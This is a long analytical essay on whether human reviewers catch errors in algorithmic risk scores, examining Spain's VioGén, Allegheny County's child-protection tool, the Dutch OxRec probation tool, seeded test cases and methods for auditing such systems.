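By 2024, current or former partners had killed 247 women whom police had previously assessed with VioGén. The ministry would not disclose their scores. The New York Times found scores for 98 murdered women in reports by a Spanish judicial agency, and 55 of them, or 56%, had been rated at negligible or low risk. (Sanz Gallardo gives the figure as 55 of 247, which would be only 22%, but the scores of the remaining women are not public.)

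One of the 55 may have been Lobna Hemid, whom VioGén rated low risk in January 2022 after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. Police accepted the score, and seven weeks later he stabbed her to death. Her neighbours said police had not interviewed them, and no one had spoken to administrators at her children's school, who had seen signs of trouble. A police report noted Hemid was tired and wanted to go home. More thorough questioning might have changed the answers on the form, so the failure may have come before the officer had a score to review.

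Most women in VioGén have low ratings, so the system could do better than chance and still have given low ratings to 56% of the murdered women. According to Eticas' figures, between 87% and 94% of active cases were at the two lowest levels from 2015 to 2021. If the ratings were random, about 90% of the murdered women would have been at those levels too. On these numbers, partners killed women with higher ratings about seven times as often as women with lower ones, despite the extra protection. This comparison is rough and may make the system look better than it is, because police reassess active cases and often lower the rating over time, while the 98 scores may come from earlier assessments.

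A system can therefore rank women usefully and still give most of those who die a low rating, because so many women are rated low. So the 55 deaths do not show how many errors an alert officer could have caught. They also leave out every woman who survived because an officer raised her rating in time.

Deciding which ratings were wrong is also difficult. According to the ministry, about 8% of women rated negligible risk and 14% of those rated low risk reported being harmed again. A woman with a 14% risk may be attacked even if her rating was accurate. It would be fairer to call a rating wrong if it differs from the one the form would have produced with all the facts police could reasonably have found, but nobody has published a count of such errors.

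### The Eticas audit and the ministry's answer

Eticas, which audits algorithms, offered to examine VioGén confidentially and for free. The ministry never accepted, so Eticas studied the system from outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, an organisation of women who have survived domestic violence. Eticas used public court data on killings from 2009 to 2019 and found 126 victims who had previously reported their killer to the police. It counted 71 of them as VioGén's "false negatives" because they had no protection order.

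That figure is also 56%, but it measures something different from the newspaper's. Judges grant protection orders, and they can grant one when VioGén's score is low or refuse one when it is high. Eticas had not seen the women's scores. It also claimed that VioGén systematically gave lower scores to murdered women without children, but it again relied on protection orders. Of the 21 childless women, 6 had received an order, compared with 48 of 100 mothers. With groups this small, the difference could be chance.

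The interviews are more useful. Eticas interviewed 31 women and surveyed seven lawyers. More than 80% of the women described problems with the questionnaire. Some had answered it while in shock, and one had an anxiety attack and went to hospital. About a third did not know what risk level they had received. Eticas recruited the women through a survivors' network and says they do not represent everyone in the system. But a small sample is enough to show that officers sometimes enter poor information, which makes a second source of facts more valuable.

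Juan José López-Ossorio, who helped create VioGén and leads the ministry's research on gender violence, dismissed the audit. "If you don't have access to the data, how can you interpret it?" he asked the BBC. This is a fair criticism of the audit's findings on false negatives, but a poor defence of the ministry, which withheld the data. He also fears that an outside audit could endanger the women whose cases are on record. Having auditors work with anonymised files on the ministry's premises would reduce that risk considerably.

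The ministry also pointed out to The New York Times that some of the killers were not the partner whom police had assessed, and those deaths clearly should not count against the score. Its other answer, that some killings came more than a year after the first assessment, is weaker. Police are supposed to keep reassessing active cases, so a late killing may mean that the later assessments failed or that police closed the case too soon.

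The ministry also says that killings are so rare that they are hard to predict, and the arithmetic supports this. VioGén's developers reported that a homicide-risk scale they added in 2019 had a sensitivity of 84% and a false positive rate of 40%. Only about 0.03% of the women assessed since 2007 have been killed. At that base rate, roughly one in 1,600 women flagged by such a scale would be a future victim, and an officer could not be expected to identify her from the flag alone.

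The ministry credits VioGén with helping to cut repeat attacks from 40% of cases to 15%. Many other things changed over the same period, including the law and the number of women who come forward, so the fall does not establish how much VioGén or the officers who check it contributed. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that nobody has good answers on how officers use the tool.

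The ministry could supply some data. Police have made more than eight million assessments, according to La Voz de Galicia's *Bajo la lupa el sistema de protección VioGén* (2026). If they changed 5% of the scores throughout, researchers would have about 400,000 changes to study. They could take women with nearly identical totals and compare those whose risk level an officer raised with those whose level stayed the same. If, for example, 25% of the first group and 14% of the second were attacked again, the officers had noticed risk that the totals missed. If the rates were equal, the result would be ambiguous, because the extra protection might have prevented attacks on the women at greater risk.

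### What VioGén 2 changed

Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) set out a new protocol that took effect on 30 June 2025. It abolished the negligible risk level, whose Spanish name, "no apreciado", suggested that police saw no risk. The ministry acknowledged that some women at this level were later seriously attacked. Four levels remain, and the low level is split in two according to whether court measures against the man are in force.

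Officers must now try to check the woman's answers against other sources, such as witnesses, relatives and documents, and mark as few questions as possible "not known". These requirements address the kind of gap that may have mattered in Hemid's case. The software also draws on 11 court and prison databases, according to El Español's *A Tulia debían llamarla cada 30 días con VioGén por su seguridad* (2026). It does not use machine learning, and its cut-offs stay the same unless somebody changes them.

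Under the instruction, the officer makes the final decision, "in agreement or disagreement" with the system. Having this in writing is good, but officers could already disagree under the old rules, and the wording doesn't show whether they now disagree in the right cases.

Later killings have revived the argument. In October 2026 the Madrid region demanded an urgent review because partners had killed eight local women in 2025, four of whom were in VioGén, all rated low risk. Infobae's *La mitad de las víctimas de violencia de género en Madrid* (2026) reports that a regional minister said the algorithms "do not work". Four cases are too few to support that. If 85% of women in the system have a low rating, four women picked at random would all have one about half the time (0.85⁴ = 52%).

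El Español's *VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas* (2026) reports that the ministry has hired Miguel Hernández University to test how well the questions predict violence and whether AI methods would do better. Borraz's *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (2026) reports that the ministry has also studied dozens of killings and attempted killings to prepare a new protocol, which the next government will have to launch. Both projects may improve the score, but an agency that wants to know whether its officers correct the score has to test the officers too.

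### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers an unusual chance to measure whether reviewers catch errors in real cases. Staff on the county's child-protection hotline decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, calculated by software from government records about the family. If the score for the risk that a child will have to leave home reaches 18, the screen labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to drop it.

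For some time the software wrongly read certain records as zero, so it displayed scores that were too low for some families and too high for others. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions staff had made. They used 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced, leaving out cases in which staff had no choice, such as reports of sexual abuse.

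Staff did pay attention to the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have earned the mandatory label, and afterwards 71%. But they followed it less often when it was wrong:

| What the screen showed | Investigated |
|---|---:|
| Mandatory label, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory label, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, should have been higher | almost 60% |
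| Score of 11 to 15, other cases | about 30% |

The first two rows imply that staff overrode 43% of the mistaken labels and slightly less than 34% of the correct ones. The difference is real but modest, and most families with a mistaken label still faced an investigation. Staff did much better with scores that were too low. When a case deserved the mandatory label, they investigated about equally often whatever score the screen showed, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

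Later visits to the families also supported their choices. Among the cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15 that they chose to investigate, the visiting social worker offered services in more than half of those with an underestimated score, compared with 15% of the others.

This is the best evidence in the section that reviewers can catch errors in serious work, and it comes from trained people making real decisions. It may not hold elsewhere, because the staff had heard the call and could open the same government records, which contained the correct values that the software had misread. They had also learned to do the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well, which is a serious question for any agency whose experienced staff are retiring.

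The errors in this study were ones a person could find by looking, such as a zero where a family has a long history. When software has all the facts right but still predicts the wrong outcome, a reviewer may have no mistake to find. The study also counted a correctly calculated score as right even if the child later came to no harm.

The study was also not an experiment. A family with an underestimated score had, by definition, a more worrying record than others with the same displayed score, so staff who partly relied on the record would have investigated that family more often without suspecting the score. Staff seem not to have recognised the fault, since De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have if the screen had shown the inputs. How staff reached their decisions makes little difference to the children, but the result gives an agency little reason to count on reviewers to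 report faults.

Spain may have material for a similar study. *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the country's Transparency Council gave the interior ministry ten days to reveal how many technical incidents there had been in both versions of VioGén. If any incidents distorted scores rather than only making the system unavailable, researchers could recalculate the scores and examine what officers did with the distorted ones.

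### Planting cases with known answers

An agency can check whether its reviewers catch errors by using seeded test cases, which have a known answer and appear unannounced among a reviewer's ordinary work. It should not test them by displaying wrong scores for real children.

For years, airports have tested screeners with software that inserts the image of a gun or a knife into the X-ray picture of a passenger's bag. If the screener stops the bag, the software displays a message that it was a test, and she looks at the real contents again. If she lets the bag through, the software notifies her and records the miss. The test puts nobody in danger and gives the airport a running count of how many inserted images each screener finds.

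A test for someone who reviews threat scores takes more work to write. The file must contain evidence that the score is wrong, which a careful person could find in the time available. One case might have a high score that rests on the arrest record of another man with the same name. Another might have a low score despite a mention of a threat to kill on page six of a statement. Several experienced assessors should agree on the answer beforehand, without seeing the software's score. Otherwise the test may only measure whether the reviewer agrees with the test's author.

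The agency also needs test cases in which the software is right, and some of these should look strange. If every strange file contained a planted error, reviewers could pass the test by overriding the software on all of them, and nobody would notice if they also did so when it was right.

The test must end before anyone acts on the planted case, so that police aren't sent to visit a fictional suspect or protect a fictional victim. A reviewer may also dismiss a real threat because it looks like a test. It helps to tell her after each decision whether the case was planted, and to require her to treat every file as real until then.

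VioGén would be harder to test this way than an airport scanner, because the officer is talking to a frightened woman rather than looking at a picture. A police force could plant files at the reassessment stage, where part of the work is on paper. It could also play officers a recorded interview with an actress and then show them a score that is too low. The officers would know the interview was a test and probably try harder, so their results would be a best case.

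### People miss what they rarely see

Testing reviewers on a training day when half of the outputs are wrong will also overestimate how well they catch errors. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes this experiment and lists many later ones with the same pattern, including searches for road hazards and for cancer in mammograms.

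*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect even in trained radiologists and US airport screeners. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* attributes part of the effect to habit: people who almost always answer "nothing there" get used to answering too quickly.

People who review flags from mass screening also rarely see a real threat. In the earlier example of a population of ten million, fewer than one flag in 100 concerned one. A person who checks very accurate software rarely sees an error either, so improving the software may make its reviewer miss a larger share of its errors. Better software would still leave fewer errors after review if the laboratory figures applied. Software that was wrong half the time would leave 3.5% of all cases wrong (50% × 7%), and software that was wrong 1% of the time would leave 0.3% (1% × 30%). But an agency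 should not assume that the catch rate it measured with the old software still holds with the new.

In all of these experiments, people looked at images or scenes. Reading a file is slower and leaves more time to reconsider, so the effect may be smaller there. It could also be larger, since a wrong risk score looks no different from a correct one.

Seeded cases make errors less rare, but the evidence that this helps reviewers catch more of them is disappointing. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies Wolfe's team tried for missing rare targets, including having two people search together and forcing people to slow down. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and it also produced more false alarms. In breast screening, inserted test images did no better than having every mammogram checked twice.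 Seeded cases are therefore worth using mainly for measurement, and an agency that wants reviewers to catch more errors will probably have to change the job, for instance by having them decide before they see the score.

To keep the measurement honest, the tests have to be nearly as rare as real errors. That makes them slow to accumulate.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a reviewer has caught all n planted errors so far. If her true miss rate is m and the tests are independent, the chance of this record is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate reasonably compatible with her record is the one at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05 gives m ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 95% confidence, her miss rate is therefore below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

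| Planted errors, all caught | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---:|---:|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For ten tests the shortcut gives 30%, which is a little too high, but a reviewer with a perfect score on ten tests could still miss one error in four. If she misses one test, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so she would need around 95 tests with only one miss to support a claim that she misses at most 5% of errors.

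A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each case gets through about 5,400 a year. If 1% of them contain planted errors, she sees 54 of these, roughly one a week. It would take her more than a year to show that she misses fewer than 5%, and five and a half years to show that she misses fewer than 1%. To reliably distinguish a reviewer who catches 90% of errors from one who catches 80%, a manager would need to test each about 200 times.

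An agency can identify bad reviewers much sooner than it can measure small differences between reviewers. Someone who approves nearly everything unread will probably miss at least four of the first five planted errors. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors would miss that many less than once in 2,000 times. The agency can therefore find out within a few weeks who is not reading the files, which is the most urgent thing to know, and skip the finer comparisons.

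Pooling reviewers' results can give a precise miss rate for the whole unit. Twenty reviewers together would face more than 1,000 planted errors a year. But the average can hide one reviewer's poor performance. If 19 of them missed 2% of the errors and the twentieth missed all of them, the unit's miss rate would be about 7%, which might look acceptable to anyone who did not check the individual records.

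The limit of 3/n also applies only to errors like the planted ones. A reviewer who has caught 300 mismatched arrest records may still overlook a threat in a language she reads badly, or one that arrives at four in the morning. When the unit discovers a real error that its reviewers missed, it should change the names and use the case in next year's tests.

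## Auditing the whole arrangement from outside

Planted errors can show whether a reviewer notices a wrong score, but not whether the software calculates its ordinary scores correctly. In 2018, the Dutch probation service began using a risk tool that had mistakes in its program. Nobody noticed them for about seven years, although a professional made the final judgement in every case. Government inspectors found the mistakes by reading the code.

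### How OxRec works

Three organisations do probation work in the Netherlands. Their staff advise prosecutors and courts about suspects and offenders, for instance on whether someone needs treatment or should stay away from a certain street. After gathering information about the person's life, a probation officer answers 13 questions in OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool. The software estimates the chance that the person will reoffend within one or two years, both for any offence and for violence, and rates the risk as low, medium or high. For any offence within two years, a chance below 30% is low, 30% to 50% is medium, and anything higher is high. Staff used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, and its results went into the reports that judges read.

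The tool gives each answer a weight, which researchers at Oxford calculated from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. For violent reoffending, misusing drugs adds 0.4117 to a person's total and being a woman subtracts 1.364. The tool then raises e to the power of the total and multiplies a basic rate of reoffending by the result. Since e^0.4117 is about 1.5 and e^−1.364 is about 0.26, drug misuse raises the estimated rate by about half, and the estimated rate for women is about a quarter of the rate for similar men.

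### The errors

Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the report that the Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate published in February 2026, identifies three mistakes in the program:

- It swapped the formulas for people who had been detained and people who had not. This made the estimates too low for the detained and too high for everyone else.
- It treated people detained for less than six months as if they had never been detained. By luck, this cancelled out the swap for them.
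- It used a weight of 0.512 for drug misuse when predicting any reoffending, instead of 0.571. This is a small error on its own, which would turn a correct estimate of 40% into about 38%.

The inspectors found these mistakes in the source code and design documents, and the version history showed that they had been there since 2018. A scientific test of OxRec before its launch could not have revealed them, because it covered the published formula, not the program staff later used.

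Other errors came from adapting the tool. The original also included migration background and severe mental illness as factors. The Dutch version left out migration background to avoid discrimination, and severe mental illness because the Dutch test data did not record it. The weights depend on one another, so the developers should have recalculated all of them. Instead, they gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because that was the share of Swedish prisoners who had one. The software also treated everyone as having no severe mental illness, so its estimates for people with psychosis were too low.

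The Dutch version also changed the definitions behind 11 of the 13 questions. The Swedish researchers counted people as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas the Dutch also counted volunteers and people looking after their children.

The pre-launch test on 15,401 Dutch people had already given reasons for caution. OxRec's AUC, a measure of how well a tool ranks people by risk, was 0.68, down from 0.75 in Sweden. The tool also greatly overestimated how many people would reoffend. The developers reduced everyone's estimate by the same factor but kept the Swedish weights.

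### How often the category was wrong

The inspectors ran every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, through both the intended calculation and the service's version.

| Category given by the service's version | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

*Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), a press release from the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, says that the risk was assessed wrongly in "approximately a quarter of the recommendations". This goes beyond the evidence. The report's figure is 21% of possible combinations, not of real people, and a combination that fits nobody counts as much as one that fits thousands. The figure also includes the effect of deliberately leaving out migration background.

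The claim that OxRec mostly underestimated risk is uncertain for the same reason. For any reoffending, the estimate was too low in 75% of the combinations. But three of the four possible answers to the question about detention are for six months or more, and the swap lowered the estimates for all three. Probably far fewer than three-quarters of the people the service advises on have been detained that long, so estimates that were too high may have been much more common among real people than in the simulation.

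### Why the professionals did not expose the fault

The explanation best supported by the report is that nobody recalculated the scores. The service had too few software tests to catch the mistakes, did not regularly check OxRec's predictions, and had no single person or body in charge of its algorithms. A few hand calculations would have revealed the mistakes, because the intended and displayed percentages differed for every combination, though sometimes by less than a percentage point.

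The mistakes were also almost impossible to see in a single case. The report partly supports this explanation. It says that staff could not see the weights and had not learned enough about OxRec to tell when it was less reliable, but the inspectors did not test whether anyone could have spotted a wrong score. Staff probably could not have. Where the estimate for any reoffending was too low, the average error was 4.9 percentage points, and nobody can tell from talking to a man that his risk is 39% rather than 34%. A Dutch officer could answer all 13 questions correctly and still get a wrong result. The hotline staff in Allegheny County had an easier task because a family's records could contradict the score.

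The report also says that probation officers often do not learn whether people reoffend, although it does not give this as a reason the fault lasted. The service used OxRec partly to make up for this lack of feedback, so staff were checking their judgement against a faulty tool. Knowing the outcomes would not have helped an individual officer much, because she would need results for roughly 400 similar people to distinguish a risk of 34% from one of 39%. The whole service scores that many people in three or four days, so it could have found the pattern once two years had passed.

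Staff heard in a training podcast that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin, which may have made them less likely to question OxRec's score. The software also showed them OxRec's result immediately before they gave their final judgement. Their judgement matched the tool's in 78% of cases, which does not by itself prove that they deferred to it. The other 22% amount to about 9,600 disagreements a year. If these were concentrated among people who had been detained, an analyst reviewing them might have discovered the swapped formulas.

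### Possible discrimination

In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec's neighbourhood score could substitute for ethnicity, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain areas. The service replied that none of the questions concerned ethnicity, and the responsible minister said the tool distinguished people by socio-economic status. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid points out that neither explained why the score could not substitute for ethnicity.

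The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers neighbourhood and income likely substitutes for race or nationality. An agency may use them only under strict conditions, which include showing that they substantially improve the predictions and that there is no reasonable alternative. The service had not shown this, so the Inspectorate concluded that its use of OxRec was prohibited. The service had also weakened its case by saying that the neighbourhood score changed the estimates by only 0% to 2% on average. If so, the score does little harm to most people but is also hard to justify.

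This does not show that OxRec discriminated in practice, because the service never compared OxRec's errors across ethnic groups. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)*, Van Bruggen (2026), the state secretary for justice, acknowledges that ignoring factors linked to reoffending could make the estimates less realistic. Van Bruggen says the service will remove a factor only if it leads to unjustified distinctions between people. To inform that decision, the service could calculate the scores with and without each factor and compare their accuracy.

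### The pause and what followed

The Inspectorate told the service's boards about its first findings in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but did not stop using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. In those seven months, staff would have used it about 25,000 times at the usual rate. Van Bruggen (2026) explained for the government, in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, that the service needed time to prepare new working arrangements. *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) says that staff now use structured professional judgement without the tool, and that a colleague may check the result. Seven months is a long time to set up those arrangements, even across three organisations. An agency that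 can't withdraw a faulty tool quickly should at least warn the people who read the tool's scores.

The government also says nobody can establish whether the errors changed any advice, because an officer's judgement can't be reconstructed. That is true of individual cases, but the service could still estimate the average effect. It has collected data since 2018, so if it kept the answers, it could recalculate the scores of real people. It could then compare the advice about people whose category was wrong with the advice about similar people whose category was right. Researchers did something similar in Allegheny County. Van Bruggen knows of no one who was demonstrably punished too harshly because of an algorithm, but this is little reassurance until somebody recalculates real cases.

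The service wants to resume using OxRec once it has checked the whole program and investigated possible discrimination. *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, the tool's entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, was last changed four days after the pause. It lists the tool as "in development" and states that researchers are repeating the Dutch validation. It also states that there is "always meaningful human intervention", although the Inspectorate had just questioned this. The government expected to report progress to parliament in autumn 2026.

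The Inspectorate and the service also disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers OxRec. The Inspectorate considers it a high-risk AI system, which would have to meet most of the Act's requirements from August 2030, but the service says it is not AI. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) find the Inspectorate's reasoning convincing at first sight, but they hesitate because people chose which factors to include and how they combine, and the computer only worked out the weights. The service can check its own arithmetic before this question is settled.

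### An audit in seven steps

An agency could use the procedure below to audit any arrangement in which software scores people and staff review the scores.

| Step | What the auditor does | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recompute scores | Calculates scores independently from the raw answers | Raw answers, displayed scores, intended formula, source code, version history |
| 2. Check calibration | Compares predicted and actual rates among local people | Dated scores, later offences, time in detention, measures imposed |
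| 3. Compare groups | Compares errors by ethnicity, sex and age | These characteristics, kept apart from the case files |
| 4. Sample reviewed cases | Has another assessor judge the files without seeing the scores | Full files, reviewers' first and final judgements, reasons, time spent |
| 5. Interview reviewers | Asks how they really use the score | Full staff list, training material, copies of the screens |
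| 6. Trace one case | Follows a person from the flag to the final action | Advice, decisions, and messages between agencies |
| 7. Check who can stop the system | Finds the person responsible and rehearses a shutdown | Written authority, fallback procedure, list of people affected |

Recalculation comes first because the other steps are hard to interpret if the scores are wrong. The auditor should write a new program from the intended formula, since copying the agency's code would copy its mistakes. She should test a random sample of real cases and some invented ones that differ in a single answer. With OxRec, comparing two invented people who differed only in whether they had been detained would have revealed the swapped formulas. If 300 random scores all match, the rule of three lets her be fairly confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. She should also compare some answers with court records,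 because even a correct formula gives a wrong score if someone enters the wrong conviction.

Calibration is the match between predicted and actual rates. If a tool gives 100 people a 20% risk, about 20 of them should reoffend. An auditor who looks only at the total can miss a serious fault, as in this invented example:

| | Predicted to reoffend | Did reoffend |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1,000 people who had been detained | 400 | 450 |
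| 1,000 people who had not | 350 | 300 |
| All 2,000 | 750 | 750 |

The total is exactly right, although the tool is wrong about both groups. Reducing everyone's score by the same factor, as OxRec's developers did, can correct a total but not this kind of error. The auditor also has to allow for what the agency did in response to each score. If a high score leads to treatment and the treatment works, people will reoffend less than predicted, and an accurate tool will seem to overestimate the risk.

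Comparing ethnic groups requires data that the agency may have chosen not to collect. A national statistics office could link the scores to its own records and give the auditor only totals, so probation officers never see anyone's ethnicity. The auditor should report several measures of fairness, since a tool can look fair on one and unfair on another, as in the dispute over COMPAS.

The sample of reviewed cases should include those where the reviewer agreed with the software. Once the auditor has recalculated the scores, she can also check whether staff disagreed with the software more often when it was wrong.

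Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid interviewed five probation officers. Some said that OxRec counted as much as their own estimate or could decide a doubtful case, while others said they could certainly depart from it. Five people cannot represent the whole service, but their answers and the podcast revealed pressures missing from the official policy, under which the tool only supported staff. An auditor should choose whom to interview and talk to them without their managers present.

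The inspectors did not trace how OxRec's scores affected advice or sentences, so the most important question remains open. They did find 97 published court judgments that mentioned its estimates, which would be a good place to start. Following a case can also expose misunderstandings between agencies. For example, a risk of about 20% counts as high in another tool the service uses, for men accused or convicted of sexual offences, while in OxRec the risk of any reoffending counts as high only from 50%. A judge who reads "high" in both reports may not know that the thresholds differ.

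The last step matters because a fault can continue after it is found. The Inspectorate thought it logical to suspend OxRec if the service could not fix it soon, but had not studied how a suspension would affect the service's work, and the service warned of serious disruption. Rehearsing a suspension beforehand would have shown how much disruption to expect. An agency should name one person who can stop the system the same day, and staff should occasionally work without it.

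### Who should carry out the audit

An agency's own auditors already have access to the code and the files, so they can easily recalculate scores after every software update. But their managers may not welcome bad news, and the auditors may share the assumptions that caused the problem. A tool's developers have a similar conflict of interest. OxRec's developers carried out its Dutch validation themselves. They reported the poorer results, but they were not checking the service's program.

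A state inspectorate can often get access that an outsider can't. The Dutch inspectors read the source code, whereas Eticas had to study Spain's VioGén from outside, without the women's scores. The Inspectorate's independence is open to question because it is part of the justice ministry, which is also responsible for probation. But Bijlsma and colleagues describe it as an independent supervisor whose judgements carry weight, and it criticised OxRec severely. It also published the probation service's objections to its findings, so readers can compare the two sides.

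University researchers or a private firm may be more independent, but not if the agency chooses the questions, can end the contract, or can stop them from publishing. The best arrangement is probably for the agency to do its own recalculations after each update and for someone outside it to do the full audit every few years. The outsider needs a legal right to see the records, and the agency should not be able to choose which cases she sees.

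### Auditing a secret system

Auditors can examine secret assessments too. In March 2020 the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reported on the FBI's applications for secret surveillance of Americans. For each application, the bureau has to persuade a court that there is probable cause to believe the person is an agent of a foreign power. People make these assessments, but an auditor can check them much like a score, by going back to the evidence. FBI rules required agents to keep a file of documents supporting every factual claim, and supervisors to check it.

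The Inspector General's staff selected 29 applications from eight field offices. The FBI could not find the supporting files for four of them. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported claims, an average of about 20 each. The FBI and the Justice Department had been doing their own accuracy reviews, but they told field offices in advance which applications they would examine, so agents had a chance to put those files in order first.

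The auditors could read classified documents, but their findings were limited. They compared each application only with its own file, so they could not tell whether an agent had left out evidence in the target's favour. They also did not judge whether the errors they found mattered, and the Justice Department later told the court that very few did. Most people under this kind of surveillance never learn of it, so they cannot correct mistakes themselves.

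A security service can give auditors access without making its methods public by having auditors with security clearance, including someone who can read code, work on its premises. The auditors should choose the cases themselves and copy the logs directly from the system, since a compromised insider could alter an extract prepared for them. They can write a full classified report for the service and its overseers, and a shorter public one that lists the records the service refused to provide.

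The public version should include the number of cases tested, the error rates and the deadline for the agency to fix each fault. Publishing the formula helps but is not enough. OxRec's formula was public, which helped van Dijck raise the problem of the neighbourhood score, but no outsider could see that the service's program did not follow it. If a formula has to stay secret, the auditor can still publish how many recalculated scores failed to match.
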